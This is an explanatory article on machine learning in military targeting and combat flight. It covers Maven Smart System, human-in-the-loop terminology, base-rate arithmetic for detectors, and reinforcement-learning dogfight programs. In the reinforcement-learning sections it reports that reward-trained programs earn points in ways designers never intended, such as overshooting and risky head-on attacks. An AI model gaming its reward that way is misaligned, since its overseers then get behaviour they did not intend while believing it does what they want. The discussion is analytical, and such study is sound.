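# Machine learning in military targeting, piloting and flight training, and the requirement of a human in the loop

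## What machine learning, a targeting cycle and a human in the loop are

Machine learning software derives its rules from data instead of receiving them from a programmer. Armed forces use it to find and recommend targets, fly combat aircraft and train pilots. As this software has moved closer to the release of weapons, officers, lawyers and campaigners have argued over whether a person must decide on each use of force. The usual term for this requirement, "human in the loop", comes from engineering. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues against the term in *The End of the Loop*, finds it in a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The loop was originally the cycle in which a machine measures something, corrects it and measures again. An attack is a less orderly cycle that involves many people and several pieces of software,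 which makes the term harder to define.

### Three kinds of machine learning

A classifier sorts its inputs into categories. To build one for aerial pictures, people label many thousands of images with what they show, such as a tank or a bus. The program uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn the pixels of a picture into a score for each category. The scores are useless at first. A training procedure compares them with the labels, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the scores mostly match the labels. The finished program might then give a new picture a score of 0.83 for "missile launcher". That number reflects how closely the picture resembles the launchers in the training set, and isn't necessarily an 83 per cent chance that a launcher is there. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, which is the score at which the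 software alerts a person. With a lower threshold, the software flags more of the launchers but also more objects that aren't launchers, such as buses.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. It acts, usually in a simulator, and gains or loses points under rules set by its designers. For example, it might gain points for getting behind an opposing aircraft and lose many for hitting the ground. Its first moves are random. Training then makes the actions that led to a higher total reward more likely. After a great many trials, the result is a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings into the next movement of the controls. Because training is based on the total reward, the program can learn to give up speed now for a shot ten seconds later. It can also learn to collect points in ways its designers never intended, because the reward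 only approximates what they want.

Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to predict the next fragment of a word in an enormous collection of documents, then train it further to follow instructions. The resulting model can write false statements as fluently as true ones. A military staff can use one to summarise reports or draft options for an attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, mentions a US start-up that advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a given target.

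All three can fail in conditions their training did not cover, because training fits the parameters to the data at hand and puts little check on what the program does elsewhere. A classifier that learned launchers from summer pictures of open desert may have learned to rely on hard shadows and pale ground, and may then miss a launcher under netting in the snow. A flying program may exploit a quirk of the simulator that real air does not have. A language model may have been trained on no text about a unit that formed last month, and still produce a confident paragraph about it. More varied training data helps, but nobody can collect examples of every condition in advance. Blanchard and Bruun count this among the known limits of military AI, and add that users often cannot predict or even notice the failures, sometimes until after serious harm.

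This weakness is especially serious in war, because the enemy has a strong incentive to change the conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, discusses the problem in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It cites hacking, false signals and other deception as reasons why weapons that pick their own targets are less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

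### The steps of an attack

A targeting cycle is the sequence of steps in an attack: find, fix, track, choose a target and weapon, strike, and assess the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US targeting manual, places that sequence inside a longer six-phase process. A commander sets objectives and priorities. The staff list targets, then work out which weapons would suit each one and what harm to civilians to expect. The commander approves, changes or rejects the list, and the forces receive their tasks. Units plan and fly the missions. Finally, analysts judge the results, which shape the next round.

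Targets planned in advance, such as a bridge or a fuel depot, pass through all of this before an aircraft takes off. By then analysts have compiled a folder on the target, and the crew mainly confirm that the earlier decisions still hold. Other targets, which were either left off the current list or unknown, come up during operations. The staff deal with them at short notice, usually within the current 24 hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general rigour with intelligence in both cases but accept that the staff may know less about a sudden target. Where one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, the manual describes a "much abbreviated" process of coordination and approval.

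For a sudden target the steps run as follows.

1. **Find.** Sensors pick up something that might be a target.
2. **Fix.** Operators turn more sensors on it to confirm what it is and exactly where it is.
3. **Track.** They keep it in view. If they lose it, they generally have to fix it again.
4. **Choose a target and weapon.** The staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. They estimate the harm to civilians, pick a weapon and obtain approval.
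5. **Strike.** The order goes out and the unit attacks.
6. **Assess.** Sensors look again to see what the weapon hit and whether to attack a second time.

The fourth step requires most of the judgement. Under the manual, estimates of civilian casualties inform the decision to strike but cannot determine it alone.

The law of war applies throughout, and the ICRC singles out three of its rules. Distinction means attackers may target only fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to minimize civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be wrong.

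### Software that recommends and weapons that select

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or weapons but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. To engage a target is to use a weapon against it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that a human has selected. Blanchard and Bruun point out that decision support can be used at almost any stage of targeting, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage, while an autonomous weapon operates only during a mission.

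A weapon is autonomous if no person intervenes between recognition of a target and the attack, whether or not it uses machine learning. Autonomous weapons react to a target profile, a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The profile can be crude, and the ICRC regards even landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* observes that the same target-recognition software could serve in a decision-support tool or control a weapon, and that software which only flies or navigates an aircraft does not make it an autonomous weapon. On the US Patriot air-defence missile system, a setting determines whether a person intervenes. Blanchard and Bruun describe a manual mode, in which the operator engages the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so.

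The vocabulary of the loop describes where that person stands. The usual definitions, which DiNapoli takes from a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, come down to this:

- **Human in the loop:** each engagement needs a human's positive approval.
- **Human on the loop:** the system engages by itself while a human watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** no human can approve or stop the individual engagement once the system is activated.

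A weapon with a human on the loop is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though a person supervises it. US policy does not use any of the three terms as its standard. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", while many states and campaigners want a treaty to use a different one, "meaningful human control".

### One truck, three ways

Suppose a drone is filming a road behind the front at dusk when a truck comes into view with a long cylinder on its bed. It could be a missile launcher or a tanker. The classifier gives "launcher" a score of 0.83, which is above the 0.70 threshold the engineers set for an alert. The table shows who makes each decision after that.

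| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the flight | People choose the training images, the alert threshold and the permitted types of target | The same, plus the time allowed for a veto | The same, plus the area and hours of the search |
| Find | Software flags the truck | Software flags the truck | Software flags the truck |
| Fix and track | Software proposes an identity and location; an officer accepts them or asks for another look | Software does both while an officer watches | Software does both |
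| Choose target and weapon | Software recommends; the officer decides | Software selects; the officer can object | Software selects within limits the commander set |
| Strike | Only on the officer's order | Unless the officer stops it | Automatic |
| Assess | An analyst reviews the film | An analyst reviews the film | An analyst reviews whatever film exists |

With a human in the loop, the officer sees a still picture, the score, a position on a map and a recommended missile with an estimate of civilian harm. The officer can send the drone to view the truck from the other side. If the officer does nothing, no missile is fired.

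An officer on the loop may see the same screen as an officer in the loop, but with a thirty-second countdown. The drone fires when the countdown ends unless the officer stops it, so an officer who is busy with another alert lets the strike go ahead.

In the version with the human out of the loop, the commander launched a loitering munition an hour earlier. This is a drone that circles over an area and dives on the targets it finds. It is set to search twenty kilometres of road for two hours and attack anything that fits the launcher profile. Nobody looks at this truck before the explosion. The commander chose only the stretch of road, the period of time and the type of vehicle. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins at activation, so the commander must judge then whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it.

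Suppose the truck is really a tanker. In the first version, the driver dies only if the officer believes the software and acts on it. In the second, the driver dies unless the officer sees the mistake within thirty seconds. In the third, the driver survives only by chance, such as through a malfunction or a bend in the road. Blanchard and Bruun similarly write that a false identification by an autonomous weapon leads directly to harm, while one by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts it. Misidentification is also more likely with some targets than others. The ICRC considers purpose-built military equipment fairly easy to tell from civilian objects, but warns that a weapon meant for utility trucks taken over by soldiers could readily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

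### What the officer's approval leaves open

The difference between "in" and "on" matters because it determines what happens when nobody acts. DiNapoli would still drop the whole vocabulary, partly because people can draw the loop wherever they like. *Principles into Practice*, a teaching card on military AI, illustrates this with a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and steers to it. The pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but not if it is the final guidance. This objection is much weaker once everyone agrees that the loop means a single engagement, because the pilot clearly approved this one.

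DiNapoli's complaint about earlier human choices is harder to answer. By the time the officer sees the truck, other people have picked the training images, set the threshold and decided which weapons the software may suggest. The officer never sees a truck that scored 0.65, because it falls below the threshold. To show the danger of looking only at the last person in the chain, DiNapoli cites the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy's first report blamed the crew, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made their errors more likely.

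The phrase also doesn't specify how carefully the human must check. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is as much in the loop as someone who studies the target for an hour. DiNapoli's military example is C-RAM, a US Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its operator must authorise it to fire, but has so little time that some critics say people in that position are effectively out of the loop.

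Some invented figures show how much can depend on the quality of the human check. Suppose 1,000 trucks use the road, five of them launchers, and the classifier flags 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other trucks. It classifies about 98 per cent of all the trucks correctly, but about 20 of its roughly 25 alerts are ordinary trucks, because ordinary trucks are so much more common. An officer with ten minutes of film for each alert has a fair chance of rejecting the false ones, but an officer with ten seconds and one cropped picture has little to go on except the classifier's score. That officer could approve all 25 strikes, and there would still be a human in the loop.

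## Machine learning that finds and recommends targets

More is publicly known about the Maven Smart System than about most other decision-support systems. US forces use it to find targets, match weapons to them and send the order to strike. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, builds it. An officer using it sees much the same thing as the officer in the truck example. Most of what outsiders know about its performance comes from the Pentagon, Palantir or people who worked on it, and very little comes from tests that others could check.

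### From drone footage to a programme of record

In Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, a Marine Corps intelligence officer, wanted software to go through it. A colleague paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage, as Kraus recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular kind of object appeared. This persuaded Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven in April 2017.

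Maven was publicly presented as a tool for sorting video. Manson (2026) reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from a book on the project, that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use it to target people and objects.

Google was an early partner. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed an open letter against the work (Pigman, *AI at war*, 2026), and Google let the contract run out the following year. Cukor had meanwhile turned to Palantir for a single display that would show the detections alongside the rest of a headquarters' information. Palantir's prototype largely beat its rivals and became the Maven Smart System. People often call both "Maven", but Project Maven is the wider programme, which also produces image-recognition algorithms, and the Maven Smart System is the platform on which officers see and use the results.

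The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began to try Maven for targeting in 2020 and was using it to help Ukraine two years later. According to Kraus, the corps sent the Ukrainians "points of interest", a euphemism that avoided implying the United States had joined the war. These often included a time stamp, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. The corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day.

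On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it formal approval and a place in the Pentagon's budget. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, puts the 2027 budget request for Maven and a companion system at $2.3 billion. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. The Marine Corps widened access on 1 October, as Vincent reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

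### One target through the system

To find a missile launcher that has just parked beside a warehouse, Maven first needs data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 separate sources, according to Manson's book, which CSIS cites. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has risen considerably since. Such systems can use data including drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult these on separate systems and sometimes collected printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor estimates that they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

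That is a recollection and nobody timed it, but it suggests that much of Maven's benefit may come from putting everything on one map, which takes a lot of database work and not necessarily any machine learning. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who directed Project Maven in its early years, raised the same issue at *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held three months into the war. He called it "a fair question" how much of the platform is AI and how much is the matching and merging of records.

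In the next step, detection, image classifiers scan the satellite picture or drone video and draw a yellow box around the launcher. The software judges each video frame separately. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the boxes in the first version flickered on and off because the classifier recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Analysts found the flickering so distracting that they soon stopped using the software.

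An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarises a 2020 exercise in which a program scanned satellite images and picked out a decommissioned tank. The soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. With practice, the analyst's check can become very quick. One officer in Manson's book describes agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Confirming that an object is a launcher does not settle whether it is lawful and sensible to attack it when a warehouse full of workers is next door.

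Before the launcher can be struck, someone has to nominate it as a target and choose a weapon. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, which CSIS describes, the user selects the detection and a recommendation algorithm ranks the units that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, says the platform also hosts tools for estimating civilian harm, and that many of the platform's tools are AI-enabled.

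The order goes out from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that people previously moved each detection by hand through eight or nine systems. Shanahan told the panel that a three-star commander usually decides on nominated targets, and that the whole process may take less than ten minutes for a target found at short notice. Another panellist, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, counted four clicks in a demonstration and compared the interface to business software.

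After the strike, sensors look at the site again. According to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal, software combines video, radar and heat readings into a list of possible conclusions about the damage. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can go through damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. A mistake at this stage therefore affects the next round of strikes. If the software wrongly concludes that the launcher survived, the warehouse may be hit again.

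In the version Manson saw in 2023 and 2024, the designers had identified six points in the cycle at which a human took part. Software was replacing the human at three of them, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) outlines how targets planned in advance, such as bridges, start out in a database that planners turn into a war plan. Maven can help with these targets too, but their locations are usually already known, and the difficulty is making sure the database is still correct. An outdated entry seems to have led to the US strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

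### What language models add

An image classifier can put boxes around launchers, but it cannot identify, for example, which air-defence units have moved since yesterday. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and search for patterns over time. He said they also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft courses of action.

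CSIS found more detail in unpublished Palantir documents. One tool answers questions about documents that the user uploads. Another lets staff who can't program build and test their own functions. A third part of the platform helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, which is a slow process, and includes a searchable library of the rules. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, Maven received detections from another company's software, and users could then query them in ordinary English.

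These tools have used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2024. Klare writes that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and have it rank them by strategic importance. Air Force Times reports that Claude also drafts a legal justification for each strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" without naming any, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) concluded that it was unclear how far the campaign relied on them. Claude's use in the system is now ending after a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. CSIS lists Google, OpenAI and SpaceX among the companies with agreements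 to supply classified networks.

Using a machine to rank targets or draft legal arguments is riskier than using it to draw boxes around objects in images, mainly because the mistakes are harder to see. If a classifier labels a bus as a launcher, the analyst can spot the error by looking at the picture. But the analyst would have to redo a language model's reasoning to discover that it ranked a communications mast fourth when it belongs fortieth. Analysts may also be less inclined to check a legal argument that is well written. Shanahan would have preferred a period of experiments away from combat, with independent tests, before anyone used these models to prioritize targets, and was "not convinced" that such testing was taking place.

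### Speed and staffing

The strongest evidence that Maven saves labour comes from Scarlet Dragon, the series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco's team watched one of the exercises and interviewed people who had built and used the system.

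A hundredfold reduction in staff is remarkable, and even a much smaller one would matter, but the comparison is loose. Probasco deliberately left out operational details, so a reader can't tell whether "performance" means targets per hour, minutes per target or something else. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets, which is easier than fighting a war. Satellites, drones and networks also improved in the two decades between the two cells, and those improvements account for some of the reduction. Another figure from the paper, 1,000 decisions an hour, is a goal that Army leaders set. Tech Brew later wrote that AI had apparently cut the work to about 20 people in the Iran war as well, but that number comes from the exercises.

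US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, which began on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, they had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Stanley told a conference that Maven had helped the military do this, and called the result "magic on the battlefield".

The Pentagon has not published how many of the first thousand targets Maven found, but there are good reasons to think that most were on a list before the war began. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at the time that the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years" of deliberate planning against this set of targets (The Washington Times, 2026). The later pace fits that account, since it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to a CSIS estimate that Pigman cites. Air Force Times, drawing on the Washington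 Post, reports that the software generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. Even if that is right, several hundred other targets may have come from somewhere else.

So the first day's total is little evidence of how fast Maven finds targets. It may be better evidence of how fast a headquarters can assign aircraft and missiles to targets it already has, a task that software also speeds up. The total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were within range. Manson, who has reported on the system for years, told Hendrix that the thousand targets need not be due to AI at all.

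CSIS calls the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. This is probably based on what one unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which helped build the system, told Manson. The official said the United States could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, computer vision raised that to 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. These figures describe capacity, and the reported total for the opening day in Iran is about a fifth of the highest one. Cooper's statement that AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds is also an official's summary, with no published timings. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Pigman how Maven had performed in the war.

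Faster targeting is useful against a launcher that will drive away in fifteen minutes, but for a bridge it mostly means that the military runs through its list sooner. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Shanahan distrusts daily target totals for this reason and remarked that ten targets might be enough if they were the right ten.

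### How often the detector is right

Published figures on Maven's accuracy are old and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began in December 2017. But Kraus writes in a review of Manson's book that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong.

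Both statements could be true, because "accuracy" can mean several things. It can mean the detection rate, which is the share of real launchers that the software flags, or precision, which is the share of its alerts that are launchers. A detector can find eight in ten launchers and still raise more false alarms than true ones. An accuracy figure is of little use to an officer who has to act on an alert unless the officer knows which measure it refers to.

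In test results that became public in early 2024, Maven made correct identifications about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Those results are nearly three years old, and image recognition has improved since. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven's performance is dramatically better than in 2024, though it gives no new accuracy figure. The trained analysts were wrong about one time in six, so perfection is the wrong standard for the software. Shanahan wants the military to compare humans alone, machines alone and the two together, using data from real operations.

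The average also hides differences between conditions. Maven's training data was skewed towards deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. A review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy*, says that the algorithms struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, and the team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine. Manson told Hendrix that at sea, spray on a small drone boat's lens could make the software lose the ship it was tracking.

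Developers can fix some of these problems quickly. Probasco describes how soldiers in the army's trials noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. That worked because the soldiers could see that something was wrong. Decoys are harder to deal with because an enemy designs them to look real, so an algorithm will probably give a good inflatable launcher a high score. Detection rates against decoys don't seem to be public, and neither does an error rate for the Iran war, which Feldstein told the panel is either classified or has never been calculated.

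Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful death. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the night in 2019 when US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that the people inside were three farm labourers on their way home. Two of them died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. This would count as a success in a test of the detector, because there was a vehicle, even though the software had not identified who was in it.

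Supporters of Maven argue that better detection will save civilians, and in some cases it surely could, such as by spotting people near a target whom a tired analyst had missed. Shabibi looked for this effect in Somalia, one of the first places where US forces used the algorithms, and found no evidence that they had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the algorithms were introduced, but this doesn't show that they caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for them may also have changed.

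### The arithmetic of rare targets

In the earlier example of 1,000 trucks, most alerts were false because launchers were so rare. A larger example makes it easier to separate the effect of rarity from that of each error rate. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 vehicles in a region are launchers, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It flags 900 launchers and 990 of the other 99,000 vehicles, so 900 of its 1,890 alerts are right, or about 48 per cent.

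The share that is right depends heavily on how common launchers are, even though the detector stays the same:

| Launchers among 100,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |

In general, if *p* is the share of vehicles that are launchers, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, then

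share of alerts that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The top row resembles a laboratory test in which half the pictures show a launcher. A developer could truthfully report from such a test that 99 per cent of alerts were right, but a unit using the same software on a real road could find that most were wrong. The share of pictures that show a launcher also changes during a war. As an air force destroys launchers, or their crews hide them, fewer pictures show one and each new alert is less likely to be right. Officers may trust the software more by then, because it worked well in the first week.

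Improving the detection rate barely raises the share of alerts that are correct. If the detector found 99 per cent of the 1,000 launchers instead of 90 per cent, it would produce 990 true alerts and 990 false ones, so half would be correct. With detection still at 90 per cent, cutting the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would leave 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, so about 90 per cent would be correct.

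A second sensor helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose a radar checks every alert from the camera and has the same two error rates. It would confirm 810 of the 900 launchers and only about 10 of the 990 other vehicles, so nearly 99 per cent of the remaining alerts would be correct. This is the best argument for joining 179 sources on one platform. However, the two sensors together would miss 190 launchers, where the camera alone missed 100. The benefit also shrinks if both sensors tend to fail on the same objects. For example, both might misidentify a tanker with a long cylinder on its bed as a launcher.

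The detector is still useful, because it cuts the number of vehicles analysts have to look at from 100,000 to 1,890. At ten minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take 315 hours, or about two full shifts for everyone in a cell of 20. At ten seconds each, one person could finish them in an afternoon. A headquarters that wants both the small staff and the fast pace will feel strong pressure to spend only ten seconds on each alert.

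### Other armed forces

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025, and Manson reports that by October ten member states were seeking to acquire it for their national forces. Central Command has reportedly used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Israel used its own systems, the Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in Gaza. RUSI lists China, Russia and the United Kingdom among the countries that now use AI in targeting.

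Ukraine has given one of the few figures on how much militaries use AI to find targets. Its deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, identifies targets and puts them on a map.

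## Machine learning that flies combat aircraft

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a program to fly a fighter in close combat, with practice fights in a simulator. Labelled pictures are of little use for this because the right move depends on what the opponent does next. Programs trained by reinforcement learning beat experienced pilots in simulation in 2020, and software built with machine learning has since flown a real F-16 against a crewed one. The US Air Force has ordered uncrewed jets whose software will choose many of their manoeuvres, but it promises that a person will order every missile launch.

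### How a program learns to dogfight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most detailed published accounts of machine learning in air combat. The team, most of whom worked for Lockheed Martin, built their program for a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

At each moment, the program's input is the state, which includes the position, speed and attitude of both its own aircraft and the opponent's, and its own aircraft's fuel. The program responds with an action, which is a setting for the throttle and for the surfaces that roll, pitch and turn the aircraft. It chooses a new action 50 times per simulated second. After each one it receives a reward, which may be negative.

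In the contest, the points that counted were for damage. A program damaged its opponent by holding it inside a cone two degrees wide, from 500 to 3,000 feet in front of its own aircraft's nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, so a close shot counted for much more than a distant one. An aircraft lost if it ran out of "health" or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no loser after 300 seconds was a draw.

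Training adjusts the program to earn the largest discounted sum of rewards:

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*₀ is the next reward, *r*₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Pope and colleagues set it to 0.99. At 50 actions a second, a reward one second away keeps only about 61 per cent of its value, and a reward ten seconds away keeps 0.7 per cent. A program trained on that sum alone therefore has almost no incentive to set up a shot ten seconds ahead.

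The team's program eased this problem by using two layers. Three policies could fly the aircraft: one manoeuvred to settle behind the opponent, and the other two manoeuvred for shots, one more aggressively than the other. A fourth policy, the selector, chose ten times a second which of the three would fly. Because the selector made fewer decisions, a hit ten seconds away kept about 37 per cent of its value in the selector's sum.

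At the start of training, a program that moves the controls at random almost never gets an opponent into the cone, so it earns no reward and has nothing to learn from. The team added smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. The program gained points for being behind the opponent and lost them for pointing its nose elsewhere or flying too low. This seems to have helped. Over 300 test fights, the version the team entered in the contest won 134 more than it lost, while a version whose selector earned or lost points only for shots by either side won 91 more than it lost.

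Shaping can also encourage unwanted tactics. The gun does no damage from far away, so a program may earn points for closing on the opponent from behind. If those points depend on closing speed, the program has a reason to arrive much too fast and fly past, which pilots call overshooting. This leaves the opponent behind it with an easy shot. To discourage overshooting, Pope and colleagues made the closing reward fade at short range, and later added a penalty for getting too close from behind.

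The two shooting policies had the opposite problem, in that their reward was missing a term. The reward depended on where the aircraft's nose was pointing but not on the direction of approach, so the policies learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. It included no penalty for nearly colliding with the other aircraft.

The program first trained against simple opponents that followed a script. Once it was beating those, the team added others, including earlier versions of the program itself, a method called self-play. There were thirty opponents besides the current version, and the training system matched the program more often against those that still beat it. The flying policies took up to a month to reach their best performance, and the selector took up to a week.

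### The 2020 contest

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether AI programs could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). The trials were preparation for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which aimed to increase trust in combat automation. Eight teams took part. On 20 August 2020, a program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0, according to the organisers at Johns Hopkins APL. The Lockheed Martin program, which lost to Heron's in the final, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

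The programs beat very good pilots, but under conditions that suited a computer. The simulator gave each program the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, whereas a real pilot may lose sight of the other aircraft in the sun or behind the pilot's own wing. Each fight was one against one with guns only, and the guns fired no simulated bullets, so an aircraft only had to hold its opponent in the cone.

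The simulation may also have favoured the programs' tactics. Pope and colleagues write that their program took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes. A head-on gun attack at fighter speeds risks a fatal collision, so a pilot has strong reasons to avoid one in a real aircraft. Some of the 5–0 margin probably came from taking risks that have no consequences in a simulator.

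### A real F-16

DARPA and the US Air Force Test Pilot School moved the experiment to the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing new flight software. The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights.

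In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

The Pentagon has not published who won the dogfights. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* notes that the department did not say when it announced the results in April 2024. The article also quotes Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, as saying in December 2023 that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Kendall was describing a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and it isn't clear whether his remark covered these flights, simulations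 or both.

So the flights are better evidence about safety than about skill. The team had trained and tested the programs to avoid collisions, stay within the aircraft's limits and obey the rules for training fights, and the safety pilots' record suggests this worked. But 21 flights are too few to rule out a fault that appears once in a hundred flights. Kendall was confident enough to fly in the aircraft on 2 May 2024, according to Johns Hopkins APL.

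By 2026 the tests had moved beyond dogfighting. In February, Lockheed Martin announced that one of its AI programs had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI* (2026). In April another program used live readings from an infrared sensor to steer the aircraft towards a target. It flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The program had to work with what a real sensor could detect, which removes part of the biggest artificial advantage of 2020. The target was a T-38, a training jet, and intercepting one is much simpler than beating a fighter that is trying to win.

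### From the simulator to the air

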